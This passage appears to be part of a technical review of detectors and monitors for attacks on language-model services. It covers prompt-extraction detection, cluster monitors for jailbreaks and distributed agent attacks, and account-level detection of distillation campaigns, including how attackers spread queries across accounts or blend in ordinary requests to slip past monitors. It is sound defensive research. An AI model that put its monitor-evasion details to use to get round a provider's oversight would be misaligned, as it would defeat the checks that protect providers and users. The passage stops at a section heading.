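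A small neural network then combines each point's similarity value with those of its neighbours, in three rounds, and labels the group as an attack or harmless. It does not use the words of the queries. Nayan and colleagues note that neither a chain nor a star is malicious in itself, so the network has to learn from labelled examples which patterns tend to come from thieves. The story writers' edit trees, which Deshmukh and colleagues built in much the same way, show that honest users also produce large, branching groups.

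### How well AdvGuard performed

In the main tests, Nayan and colleagues mixed queries from four attack methods into five sets of harmless text, including school maths problems and film-review sentences. They used one attack query for every nine harmless ones. AdvGuard detected 91% to 100% of the attack queries and flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones, usually less than 1%. Its memory helped most against LeakAgent, an attack that trains a model to extract secrets. AdvGuard detected at least 94% of LeakAgent's queries, compared with about 35% and 71% for two stateless detectors.

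Most services would receive far fewer than one attack query in ten. If only one query in 1,000 came from an attack, then with 98% recall and a 3.4% false-positive rate, about 97% of the flagged queries would be harmless.

Some of the published scores also don't seem to fit the stated mix of nine harmless queries for each attack query. For one test, the paper reports a recall of 99.95%, a false-positive rate of 3.40% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.98. With the stated mix, F1 should be about 0.87. The reported score would fit roughly equal numbers of attack and harmless queries.

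The most useful tests here use conversations, where harmless users naturally return to the same subject. The table shows the share of harmless queries that simpler and more complete versions of AdvGuard flagged in three conversation datasets. Every version detected more than 99% of the attack queries.

| Check | OASST1 | WildChat | ChatAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total similarity of at least 0.5 | 29.5% | 49.6% | 68.6% |
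| The same, with at least 10 queries in the group | 5.6% | 9.5% | 17.7% |
| Outlier test | 0% | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Outlier test and classifier | 0% | 3.2% | 0% |

The zeros probably understate the false-positive rate slightly, because the complete system flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless queries in a separate test on the same three collections.

The check in the top row is very weak, since a single pair of similar queries can reach a total of 0.5. Requiring ten queries removed about three quarters or more of the false alarms in every collection. The outlier test removed most of the rest in two of the three collections, but it considers only groups of at least 30 queries, so some of the improvement may come from waiting longer rather than from the statistics. Nayan and colleagues did not report testing a simple minimum of 30 queries. The classifier then halved the false alarms on WildChat, which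 is worthwhile but a much smaller gain than the one from counting.

The paper's direct evidence that the pattern of links matters comes from comparing AdvGuard's network with a simpler one that ignores how the links connect. The simpler network was right only 40% of the time on average, while AdvGuard's was right almost every time. However, random guessing between two answers would be right about half the time, so the simpler network may not have been a fair comparison.

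AdvGuard generalised well from one kind of prompt theft to another. When the researchers trained it on three of the attack methods and tested it on the fourth, it caught 99.98% of the attacks on average and raised no false alarms. They also used it to protect four small models from two attacks that adjusted their queries based on the models' answers. These attacks recovered the exact system prompt 73% to 95% of the time without a defence, and at most 1% of the time with AdvGuard.

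These results all apply to a single session. AdvGuard assumes that related queries arrive in the same session, and Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who work across several sessions or accounts. An operator could track a user's whole history instead, but the measured false-positive rates might not hold, because writers and other honest users spread related prompts over many conversations.

### What the 30-query wait means for short attacks

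AdvGuard examines a group only once it contains 30 queries, which is too late to detect some confidence-guided attacks. On two of Formento and colleagues' three tasks, the average successful attack tried fewer than 30 versions (about 26 for film reviews and 11 for yes/no questions), so it would be over before AdvGuard first examined the group. The detector that judges single queries would not catch these attacks either, because it looks for attempts to obtain a system prompt.

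If each version takes two calls, as the published counts suggest, and AdvGuard linked all of them, the first check would come sooner, after about 15 versions. The average film-review attack would produce a group of about 51 queries, enough to reach that check. The average attack on a yes/no question would still finish before it, at about 22 queries.

An operator could lower the minimum, but Nayan and colleagues found that recall became unstable when the minimum was as low as ten. Those tests involved prompt theft, where the attacker's questions can vary a lot. Versions of one review that differ by a few words are much more alike, so a classifier might recognise them sooner. The operator would have to train it on new examples and test it again.

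The outlier test can also miss someone who attacks many reviews. Attacking one review among ordinary queries creates one unusually large group, but attacking hundreds, as the researchers did, creates hundreds of groups of broadly similar size, and perhaps none stands out. In the invented session above, replacing one of the groups that scored 2 with a second group scoring 23.2 would lower G from 2.8 to about 1.9, below the cutoff. AdvGuard would then send neither group to the classifier, even though the session would contain twice as much attack activity.

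A late flag can help an operator find the account afterwards, but it can't stop the attack that triggered it. For attacks this short, the operator needs a second check that works on about ten queries.

### How the cluster monitor works

A language model can judge a small group because it reads the queries themselves. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor on this principle to catch hackers who split a job into harmless-looking tasks and give them to AI agents on different accounts. For each new request, the monitor works as follows:

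1. A language model rates how suspicious the request is, from 0 to 1, using only the current conversation.
2. The monitor embeds the conversation and compares it with the average embedding of each existing group. The groups contain conversations from all users.
3. The conversation joins the closest group if it is similar enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. Each group keeps a list of its most suspicious conversations, without exact copies.
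5. If the request looks fairly suspicious, or the group has collected enough moderately suspicious conversations, a second check begins. A language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to allow the request.

Comparing a request with one average per group takes much less work than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The second check is slower, but so few requests reach it that about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

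As it stands, the monitor would probably miss a confidence-guided attack. It would group the near-identical film reviews together but give each a suspicion rating near zero, so the group would never reach the second check. To catch the attack, an operator would have to start that check whenever a group contained enough near-duplicates, even if none looked suspicious.

The operator would also have to rewrite the second model's instructions, which Brown and colleagues publish in full. They instruct the model to treat repetition within one session as weaker evidence than similar activity in several sessions. They also instruct it not to refuse a request just because someone mentions software vulnerabilities, and warn that the policy may block legitimate security work. Giving less weight to repetition within a session seems a reasonable way to protect honest users who repeat themselves, but it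 would give the same benefit of the doubt to someone who ran a confidence-guided attack in a single session.

### False alarms from reading groups

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues hid 50 hacking tasks among records of harmless coding and web activity. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false alarm if the monitor refused anything in it.

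| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Cluster | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Cluster | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Cluster | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The benefit is clearest in the last two rows, where the cluster monitor caught the same share of attacks as the stateless monitor with fewer than half the false alarms. The number of false alarms is still large. In the paper's example stream of 272 attack conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, the cluster monitor would interrupt about 1,170 harmless conversations at that setting, compared with about 2,450 for the stateless monitor.

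Six testers spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor and found that ambiguous examples could stay in a group's memory too long, causing the monitor to flag harmless requests. Brown and colleagues responded by removing duplicates and showing the second model only the most suspicious examples. This should stop old, borderline cases from piling up, but it could also give the model a skewed view of a harmless group, such as a computer-security class, by leaving out its most ordinary questions.

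Sabolić and colleagues tested their own version of the monitor on automated jailbreaks, which are closer to the confidence-guided attack. These jailbreaks repeatedly revise a prompt until a safety classifier lets it through. The success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking fell from 77% against a stateless classifier to 0% against the cluster monitor, and that of PAIR fell from 80% to 9%. This is the best available evidence that examining similar queries as a group can stop a step-by-step search on a language model, although attackers who adapt to the defence can still succeed.

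The cluster monitor blocked ten times as many harmless queries as the stateless classifier alone (3.5% compared with 0.35%). On a service with a million harmless queries a day, that would mean 35,000 refusals instead of 3,500. Sabolić and colleagues think better instructions for the second model might reduce the number, but they did not test this.

### Fixed rules compared with learned second checks

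A fixed rule is the easiest to explain to the people it flags. AdvGuard's classifier provides no comparable explanation because it classifies a diagram of similarities, so anyone handling a complaint would have to read the queries and judge them afresh. A language model could explain each decision in writing, but the version Brown and colleagues built returns only a score and a decision. A model's written explanation also may not reflect how it reached its verdict.

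Someone has to notice when a fixed rule's settings need changing. AdvGuard needs less adjustment because it calculates its similarity threshold from sample traffic and compares each group with others in the same session. However, its classifier needs labelled examples of attacks and of harmless repetition, and none of the papers discussed here provides these for confidence-guided attacks. An operator can change how a language model judges groups by rewriting a page of instructions. But if the developer withdraws the model, its replacement may judge borderline groups differently, so the operator would have to repeat the tests.

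A fixed count flags the same sorts of people every time, such as prompt writers, novelists and companies that run batch jobs. This is unfair to them, but it is predictable, so an operator can make exceptions for known cases. The learned checks can make fewer mistakes, but it is harder to predict whom those mistakes will affect.

AdvGuard's classifier can't distinguish a novelist writing about dragons from an attacker asking for hidden instructions if their queries form the same pattern. A language model can, because it reads the text of the queries, but an attacker can write text meant to mislead it. Brown and colleagues therefore tell their second model to treat everything in the prompts as untrusted. Neither kind of check can determine that a company sending altered reviews is testing its own product, and automated evaluation pipelines cause similar confusion when a provider looks for attack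 campaigns across accounts.

For short attacks on text, the most promising approach is probably to count near-duplicates of the same text and, at about ten, ask a language model whether the changes look like drafting, routine processing or a search for a wrong answer. Most traffic would never reach the model, which is more expensive to run than the count, and the model would not need 30 queries or a collection of labelled attacks. Awkward wording from synonym swaps might also help it recognise an attack. None of the papers discussed here has tested this combination. Sabolić and colleagues' monitor blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, which suggests that the language model would also make a good many mistakes.

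## Detecting campaigns spread over many accounts

An attacker can stay below a per-account limit by spreading queries over several accounts. For example, someone who needs 51 queries to attack a film review could send five or six from each of ten accounts, and no account would reach a limit of ten near-duplicates.

The large campaigns that providers have reported so far were instead for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model. Someone doing this wants good answers and has no reason to ask how confident the model is or to try to lower that confidence. Of the three rules, only the one about repetition is much use here, and the repetition may not be visible until the provider looks at many accounts together.

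### Reported campaigns

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It describes the signs of such a campaign as a very large volume of queries on a few subjects, highly repetitive structure, and content that would be valuable for training a model. A typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. Anyone might send that prompt once, but Anthropic describes variations of it arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

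In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accused seven Chinese companies, including the same three. It attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, the largest such campaign Anthropic has measured. Three of the cases show how differently a campaign can spread its work:

| Company accused | Reported activity | Accounts | Queries per account per day |
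|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day at the peak | Over 3,500 | About 850 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 requests in 20 days | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | 5,380 | About 6 |

A daily limit might stop accounts that send 850 queries, although a busy company's program can easily send that many. It would not stop accounts that send six, which is close to the average of about four among ChatGPT users in Gill and colleagues' study. The Moonshot queries were also real people's requests. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded them from customers who thought they were using its own Kimi models, showed the customers Claude's answers, and saved some of the exchanges for training.

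In the Alibaba case, every request contained the same inserted prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Removing fixed instructions before comparing queries, as suggested earlier to protect batch jobs, would delete one of the clearest signs of such a campaign. A provider could compare the instructions separately and investigate why thousands of supposedly unrelated customers use identical ones. Sometimes the cause will be innocent, such as a popular app or a prompt that someone published online.

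Another of the accused companies began with a trial of over 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. It then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider that recognises a trial like this might be able to act before most of the data is collected.

The totals are rough. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported that Anthropic had earlier told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June. The September count is five times as high, but the two periods only partly overlap, and Anthropic may also have linked more traffic to Alibaba as it investigated.

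Google cited a similar attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists some of the signs in the advisory, including accounts with similar registration and payment details, new accounts that reach maximum usage immediately, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

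None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Alibaba had also not responded when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published by the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who said distillation is a common technique and the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese companies. SenseTime was one of the seven companies Anthropic accused in September.

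Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts against its logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. Its descriptions of the traffic are still useful for designing a detector, whoever sent the queries. But they don't show that the queries alone would have revealed the campaigns. Anthropic traced the February campaigns partly through network addresses and request metadata, and the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods. If an attacker hides these links, the provider has to detect the campaign from the queries alone.

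### Checking each account separately

PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) checks each account separately for model extraction. Extraction means using a model's answers to copy the model or some of its abilities, so it includes unauthorized distillation. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same account. An ordinary user's distances should roughly follow a bell curve. An attacker who generates queries by making small changes to a few starting images produces too many short distances, which distorts the curve.

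PRADA's original scoring works poorly on text queries. When Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested it in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, it flagged 51.6% of harmless users and 49.0% of attackers, which is about as accurate as random guessing.

A better test of each account would still have difficulty detecting a campaign in which no account did anything unusual. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated campaigns in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week. Each account sent about 33, a volume chosen to match an ordinary user's. Monitors that judged each account separately caught at most 1% of these campaigns.

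### Comparing new traffic with old traffic

Liu and colleagues therefore test a whole window of traffic, which can come from one account or from many. Their method needs no examples of attacks:

1. Collect past queries that are believed to be harmless, and embed them.
2. Repeatedly draw two batches from this collection and measure how much they differ.
3. Set a threshold that 95% of these differences fall below.
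4. Compare each new window of 1,500 queries with 20 batches of past queries, and average the differences.
5. Flag the window if the average exceeds the threshold.

The measure of difference is called maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, it is:

difference = W + R − 2B

W is the average similarity between two queries in the new window, R is the average similarity between two queries in the past batch, and B is the average similarity between a new query and a past one. Suppose harmless queries have an average similarity of 0.30 to one another. If the new window and the past batch are both harmless, W + R − 2B = 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. If the new window contains only queries from a distillation campaign, they might have an average similarity of 0.50 to one another and 0.35 to past queries, which gives 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.70 = 0.10.

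When a campaign is mixed with harmless traffic, the expected difference shrinks with the square of the campaign's share of the window. In this example, it falls from 0.10 to 0.001 if the campaign makes up 10% of the window, and to 0.00025 at 5%. The detector has to distinguish that difference from the random variation between harmless batches.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of harmless and hostile queries. The table compares it with two older methods that they adapted to the same windows. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of normal traffic, adjusted for how that traffic is spread out.

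| Method | Harmless windows flagged | Caught at 5% hostile | Caught at 10% hostile | Caught at 100% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window test | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

The window test flags fewer harmless windows than the roughly 5% expected from a threshold at the 95th percentile. The averaging in step 4 probably explains much of the difference, because an average of 20 comparisons varies less than the comparisons between single batches used to set the threshold.

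The test works much better with a larger window. On five of the combinations, it caught 1.2% of campaigns that made up 5% of a 100-query window, and 74.4% of those that made up 5% of a 1,500-query window. A provider can collect 1,500 queries quickly by combining many accounts, but an alarm then shows only that something in the window is unusual, not which accounts are responsible.

Attackers can also choose queries that look more like normal traffic. In one test, this lowered recall from 84% to 70% at a 5% share, but it made the copied model less accurate.

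### The window test on real weekly traffic

Liu and colleagues drew the harmless windows in their tests from the same collections as the past queries. But a provider has to compare this week's traffic with earlier weeks, and people's interests change. Khilar tested this comparison on WildChat, treating each internet address as an account and using the preceding weeks to set thresholds meant to raise false alarms 1% of the time.

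The same kind of window test raised false alarms 11.6% of the time. A provider running it weekly would get about six false alarms a year instead of one every two years. The test detects any change in what people ask about, such as one caused by a school holiday or a big news story.

When Khilar set the threshold using the test weeks themselves, which a provider can't do in advance, the test caught 58% of campaigns made of maths questions at a 1% false-alarm rate. The problem is that a threshold set from past weeks doesn't stay accurate.

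The 11.6% figure, measured when harmless traffic changed, is closer to a provider's situation than the 0.3% figure, which applies when that traffic stays the same. However, paid API traffic might be steadier than WildChat's.

### Looking for accounts that move together

Khilar's main detector looks for a suspicious group of accounts instead of a change in the traffic as a whole. It summarises what each account asked about during the week and adjusts for what was normal in the previous four weeks. It then finds the accounts that depart from normal in the same way and gives the group a score:

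score = log(concentration on a broad topic) − log(concentration of near-copies)

Concentration is 1 when the queries are no more alike than independent ones, and higher when they bunch together. Suppose a group has a topic concentration of 40 and a near-copy concentration of 2. Its score is log(40) − log(2), or about 3.0 with natural logarithms. A group of colleagues who paste the same template might have concentrations of 40 and 25, for a score of about 0.5. (These numbers are invented.)

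Near-copies therefore lower a group's score, the opposite of their effect under the first rule. Khilar expected this to help because training datasets often cover a topic without repetition, while harmless groups share templates. Further tests didn't support that explanation. Adding exact repeats to a campaign lowered detection only from 79% to 73%, and the detector caught human-written maths questions more often than generated ones. It seems to flag any group of accounts focused on a subject ordinary users rarely ask about.

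The score's practical advantage is that it compares two properties of the same group, so changes in the overall traffic mostly cancel out. The table shows how often two of the detectors caught each kind of campaign over 24 test weeks:

| Campaign's queries | Khilar's main detector | Window test |
|---|---|---|
| Generated maths questions | 93% | 60% |
| Generated coding tasks | 62% | 32% |
| Generated tasks on many subjects | 1% | 1% |
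| Real user prompts on one narrow subject | 12% | 27% |
| Random real user prompts | 1% | 1% |
| False alarms | 0.7% | 11.6% |

Both detectors missed campaigns that covered many subjects. This is a serious gap because a company training a general assistant would want varied answers. The campaigns in Anthropic's reports concentrated on a few areas, such as coding and using software tools. But coding is also a common use of Claude, so a coding campaign might stand out less in Claude's traffic than it did in WildChat.

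Khilar developed these methods on the same 24 weeks, which can make results look better than they are. Khilar then fixed every setting and tested the detectors once on 17 later weeks. The main detector still caught 86% of the maths campaigns and raised false alarms 1.8% of the time, so a provider can probably expect about twice the false-alarm rate it aims for.

An alarm from this detector gives investigators somewhere to start. In the earlier tests, 94% to 100% of the accounts in a correctly flagged group belonged to the campaign, but the group included only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts. The cluster monitor described earlier would probably miss such a campaign, because requests for maths answers rarely look suspicious.

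### Harmless groups set the limit

Khilar's central argument is that a campaign can be detected only if it looks more coordinated than the most coordinated group of harmless users. A homework deadline can send hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts can send similar prompts from several accounts. There will always be some groups like these, so a coordination detector's threshold has to be high enough to exclude them.

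Suppose the most coordinated harmless group scores about 1.2 in a typical week, but a large online course produces a score of 3.0 in one week out of ten. To keep false alarms at 1%, the provider must set the threshold above 3.0. A campaign that scores 2.8 then goes unnoticed every week, even in the nine weeks out of ten when the highest harmless score is about 1.2.

Some campaigns may be impossible to catch reliably with any test of the queries. Let π be the share of harmless weeks that contain a group whose queries follow the same pattern as the campaign's, and let α be the share of harmless weeks that the provider is willing to flag. Khilar shows that:

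recall ≤ α / π

If π = 10% and α = 1%, then 100 of every 1,000 harmless weeks contain the look-alike group, and the detector may flag at most 10 of the 1,000. Even if all ten flags fall on those 100 weeks, the detector flags only 10% of them. It can't distinguish these weeks from weeks with the campaign, so it catches the campaign at most 10% of the time. To reach 90% recall, the provider would have to accept false alarms in at least 9% of harmless weeks.

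The proof assumes that the harmless group and the campaign are statistically identical and that the group's appearance is unrelated to the rest of the week's traffic. Real groups will rarely match a campaign so exactly, and a small but lasting difference can be enough to eventually detect the campaign. But because of the bound, a more sophisticated detector wouldn't necessarily help. The provider may need different information that separates the two groups, such as payment details.

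Relayed requests like those in the Moonshot case fit the assumption most closely, since the queries come from ordinary users. Khilar thinks they may be impossible to detect from queries alone. A relay account might still look odd if it mixed many people's conversations, but Khilar didn't test this.

### Benchmark runs look like distillation

Companies often test a model on a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers. Khilar simulated harmless teams that ran GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, from 3 or 10 accounts. These runs triggered the main detector in 79% to 80% of the 24 development weeks, about as often as a distillation campaign did, and in 87% to 88% of the 17 later weeks.

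The team and the distiller may be sending the same questions and differ only in what they do with the answers, so these alarms aren't really a mistake in the calculation. A benchmark on many subjects caused far fewer alarms, in 2% to 7% of weeks, for the same reason the detector missed broad campaigns.

Khilar built a second detector that considers only the direction in which each account departs from normal traffic, not how far. In the later weeks, it flagged 34% of the benchmark runs from 3 accounts and all of those from 10 accounts. A provider could ask customers to register their benchmark runs in advance, but a distiller could register too.

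### Small campaigns in large services

In the main tests, the 50 hostile accounts made up 14% to 50% of all the accounts being monitored. On a service with 100,000 active accounts, they would be 0.05%. Khilar approached this problem by combining accounts from different weeks into larger populations while keeping the maths campaign the same size:

| Accounts monitored | Hostile share | Campaigns caught by the main detector |
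|---|---|---|
| 250 | 20% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 2% | 42% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 0% |

These figures are optimistic, since Khilar set the thresholds using the test data. At hostile shares of 2.5% or below, no detector that could be used in practice had both an acceptable false-alarm rate and useful recall. (This is a share of accounts, whereas Liu and colleagues' 5% is a share of queries. The two are roughly comparable here, because each hostile account sent about as much as an ordinary one.)

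The campaign's accounts were still unusual enough to detect in a larger population, but the detector picked out other groups first. When Khilar gave it the correct list of accounts, their score exceeded the threshold at every population size. A version that scored up to 20 groups found 93% to 100% of the campaigns, again with thresholds set on the test data. With thresholds that a provider could calculate, its false-alarm rate was 5% at best.

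This is the most important negative result for a large provider, though it may not fully apply to a campaign like the one Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. Those accounts were so active that they would make up a much larger share of queries than of accounts. The result applies more directly to a campaign that spreads its queries thinly across its accounts.

### What hiding costs the attacker

Attackers can make a campaign harder to detect by mixing in ordinary requests or by choosing queries that resemble them. When half of each hostile account's queries were ordinary, the main detector caught none of the campaigns in the later weeks. The second detector still caught 50% to 57% of them, because the accounts kept deviating from normal in the same direction.

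If some difference remains, a patient provider can add up evidence over several weeks. The average time needed is about:

weeks = ln(1/α) / D

D measures how much evidence one week provides. With α = 1%, the numerator is about 4.6, so a campaign with D = 0.5 would take about nine weeks to detect. An attacker who halves D doubles the detection time to about 18 weeks, during which the collection continues.

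Evading detection also uses up queries that could have gone towards training. Khilar trained a small model on the answers from each campaign and tested it on school maths. An easily detected campaign of 3,000 queries raised the model's score by 10.4 percentage points. The most effective campaign that evaded every detector raised it by 4.4 points, or 42% as much.

That result is encouraging for providers, but it comes from one very small model and one subject. A different model, which apparently already had the necessary maths skills, gained 9.8 points from 100 queries and nothing more from 900. A detector that needs a large volume of traffic would not stop that. A company that relays its own customers' requests has a steady supply of natural-looking queries, so it may not face the same trade-off.

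### Keeping the comparison data clean

Both projects define normal traffic from past traffic, so an earlier campaign that went undetected can distort the comparison. Liu and colleagues replaced some of their harmless reference queries with hostile ones. When hostile queries made up 1% of the reference, recall for campaigns that made up 5% of a window fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the reference, the test caught almost none of those campaigns and flagged 62.7% of harmless windows. A harmless window differs from a 5% hostile reference about as much as a 5% hostile window differs from a harmless reference.

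Khilar found a similar weakness when a campaign grew gradually during the weeks used to set the threshold. Detection by the main detector fell from 95% to 12%. Comparing new traffic with an older, fixed sample raised detection to 44%, but false alarms rose to 5.2%.

Providers that start monitoring now can't assume that their recent logs are clean, because the US advisory dates the first campaigns to late 2024. This could be a real obstacle to using the logs as a reference, so it would be sensible to first remove accounts already banned for distillation.

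### Starting from accounts already under suspicion

Query comparisons seem much more useful once the provider has found part of a campaign by other means. Khilar gave the system 30% of a campaign's accounts and asked it to find others that departed from normal traffic in the same way. It recovered 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts in populations of 2,500 to 10,000, where 0.5% to 2% of accounts were hostile. Searching without known accounts had failed at these sizes. Khilar assumed the provider knew how many accounts to look for, so real results would probably be worse.

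A provider could find the first accounts through shared payment cards, registration details or links to a known reseller. Anthropic says it starts in a similar way, using metadata and irregular activity to find accounts connected to proxy services, which resell access to its models. It then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually. In February, it described one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. A shared proxy therefore does not prove that every account behind it belongs to the same campaign. Comparing the queries could help separate the distiller's traffic from other customers' requests.

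## Setting thresholds and testing the rules

How strict a rule needs to be depends on how rare attacks are. Take an invented service with 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which are running attacks in a given week. A rule with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1% per account sounds good, but it flags 90 attackers and 9,999 harmless accounts. Its precision is about 0.9%, so more than 99 in 100 flagged accounts are innocent. In general:

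precision = (hostile share × recall) / (hostile share × recall + harmless share × false-positive rate)

For half of the flagged accounts to be attackers, the rule could flag only 90 harmless accounts, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%. Even if the rule caught all 100 attackers, its precision would rise only to 1.0% if it still flagged 1% of harmless accounts.

Computer security has long had this problem. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small network that recorded 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one in 100,000 harmless events, about two thirds of its alarms would be real intrusions. With a false alarm on one in 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% would be, and Axelsson expected staff to stop paying attention to the alarms. Axelsson based this on research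 on power station and factory operators, because nobody had tested it with intrusion alarms.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector of malicious computer commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected. They later attributed this to the base rate, but they still preferred to have analysts sort through extra alarms rather than miss attacks.

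That choice depends on having enough analysts. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a figure of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, reviewing the 10,089 accounts flagged in the example would take about 840 hours, or a full week's work for 21 people. It would also leave only five minutes per account, which is not long to read someone's queries. An operator can also set the threshold to fit the staff available. If reviewers can check 500 accounts a week, the threshold has to be strict enough to flag no more than that.

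Published tests often hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations of detectors for AI agents that have been hijacked or behave abnormally. In test sets that mixed harmless and bad cases, 16% to 86% of the cases were bad. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested themselves had a respectable AUC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, 7.6% of its alarms would be real. If one session in 10,000 were an attack, as with the accounts in the example, about one alarm in 2,500 would be real.

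### Combining the three rules

Requiring several weak rules to fire together can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose, again with invented rates, that the near-duplicate rule fires on 5% of harmless accounts, the confidence-request rule on 2% and the falling-confidence rule on 5%. If the rules fire independently, all three fire on 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.005% of harmless accounts, or about 50. If each rule also independently catches 89% of attackers, all three catch about 70 of the 100. The operator then flags about 120 accounts with a precision of 58%.

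Now suppose 1,000 of the harmless accounts belong to people testing whether a model's stated confidence is accurate. They ask how confident the model is on many slightly different versions of the same questions, so they all trip the near-duplicate and confidence-request rules, and half of them also trip the falling-confidence rule. This adds 500 harmless accounts to the flagged group and lowers precision to 11%.

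An operator who measured each rule separately would barely notice these testers, because they make up only 0.1% of accounts. The three false-positive rates would rise to about 5.1%, 2.1% and 5.05%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate of 54 harmless accounts flagged by all three rules, but the actual number would be about 550.

Multiplying the rates fails because an account that trips one rule is more likely to trip another. This is partly built into the rules. The falling-confidence rule needs a series of similar queries with readable confidence values, so it mostly applies to accounts that have already tripped the other two. If the rules separately fire on 5%, 2% and 5% of harmless accounts, all three together could fire on anywhere from 0% to 2%. At 2%, they would flag nearly 20,000 harmless accounts, and precision would be about 0.35%. The operator therefore has to measure how often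 the rules fire together.

The table compares three ways to combine the rules:

| Accounts flagged | Attackers | Harmless, without testers | Harmless, with testers | Precision, without and with testers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule fires | 100 | 115,538 | 116,423 | 0.09%, 0.09% |
| At least two fire | 97 | 4,400 | 5,395 | 2.2%, 1.8% |
| All three fire | 70 | 50 | 550 | 58%, 11% |

Testers make up a small share of the accounts flagged by the loosest combination of rules, which flags many other people, but most of those flagged by the strictest. Flagging accounts that match any rule is unworkable for selecting accounts for human review, though it could select them for an automatic check that uses little compute.

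Requiring a user to trip all three rules also makes evasion easier, because an attacker only has to avoid one. An attacker who uses only labels, for example, would always pass. Assuming that attackers trip the rules independently therefore overstates how many the operator would catch, since real attackers can choose which rule to avoid.

A weighted score is a compromise in which each rule that fires adds points, and rules that harmless accounts seldom trip add more. A common choice for a rule's points is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio used earlier for confidence requests, which is the share of attackers the rule flags divided by the share of harmless accounts it flags.

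In the example, the near-duplicate and falling-confidence rules each add about 1.25 points, and the confidence-request rule adds about 1.65. An account starts at −4 because about one in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker. An account that trips all three rules therefore ends at about 0.15, which means odds of 1.4 to 1, or a 58% chance that it is hostile.

Adding logarithms in this way also assumes independence, so the score has the same weakness as the multiplication. It would give calibration testers who trip all three rules a 58% chance of being attackers, when the correct figure for such accounts is 11%. With only three yes-or-no rules, the operator can avoid the assumption by counting how many harmless accounts in past logs show each of the eight possible combinations. A score is more useful when the evidence comes in degrees, because 200 near-duplicates can then count for more than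 ten.

A different kind of check, such as reading the changes between versions, might separate the testers from the attackers, but adding more signals of the same kind wouldn't. If the check cleared 90% of the testers who trip all three rules and cleared no attackers, 50 testers would remain and precision would rise to 41%.

The operator can also combine signals over time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of waiting before responding, instead of acting on every signal or ignoring them all. Suppose the operator in the opening example acts only on accounts that the rule flags two weeks in a row. If the weeks were independent, this would leave 81 attackers and about 100 harmless accounts, for a precision of 45%. But a tester is likely to do the same work the next week and be flagged again, and an attack of 51 queries may finish within an hour, before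 the operator acts.

### Why false-positive rates are hard to compare

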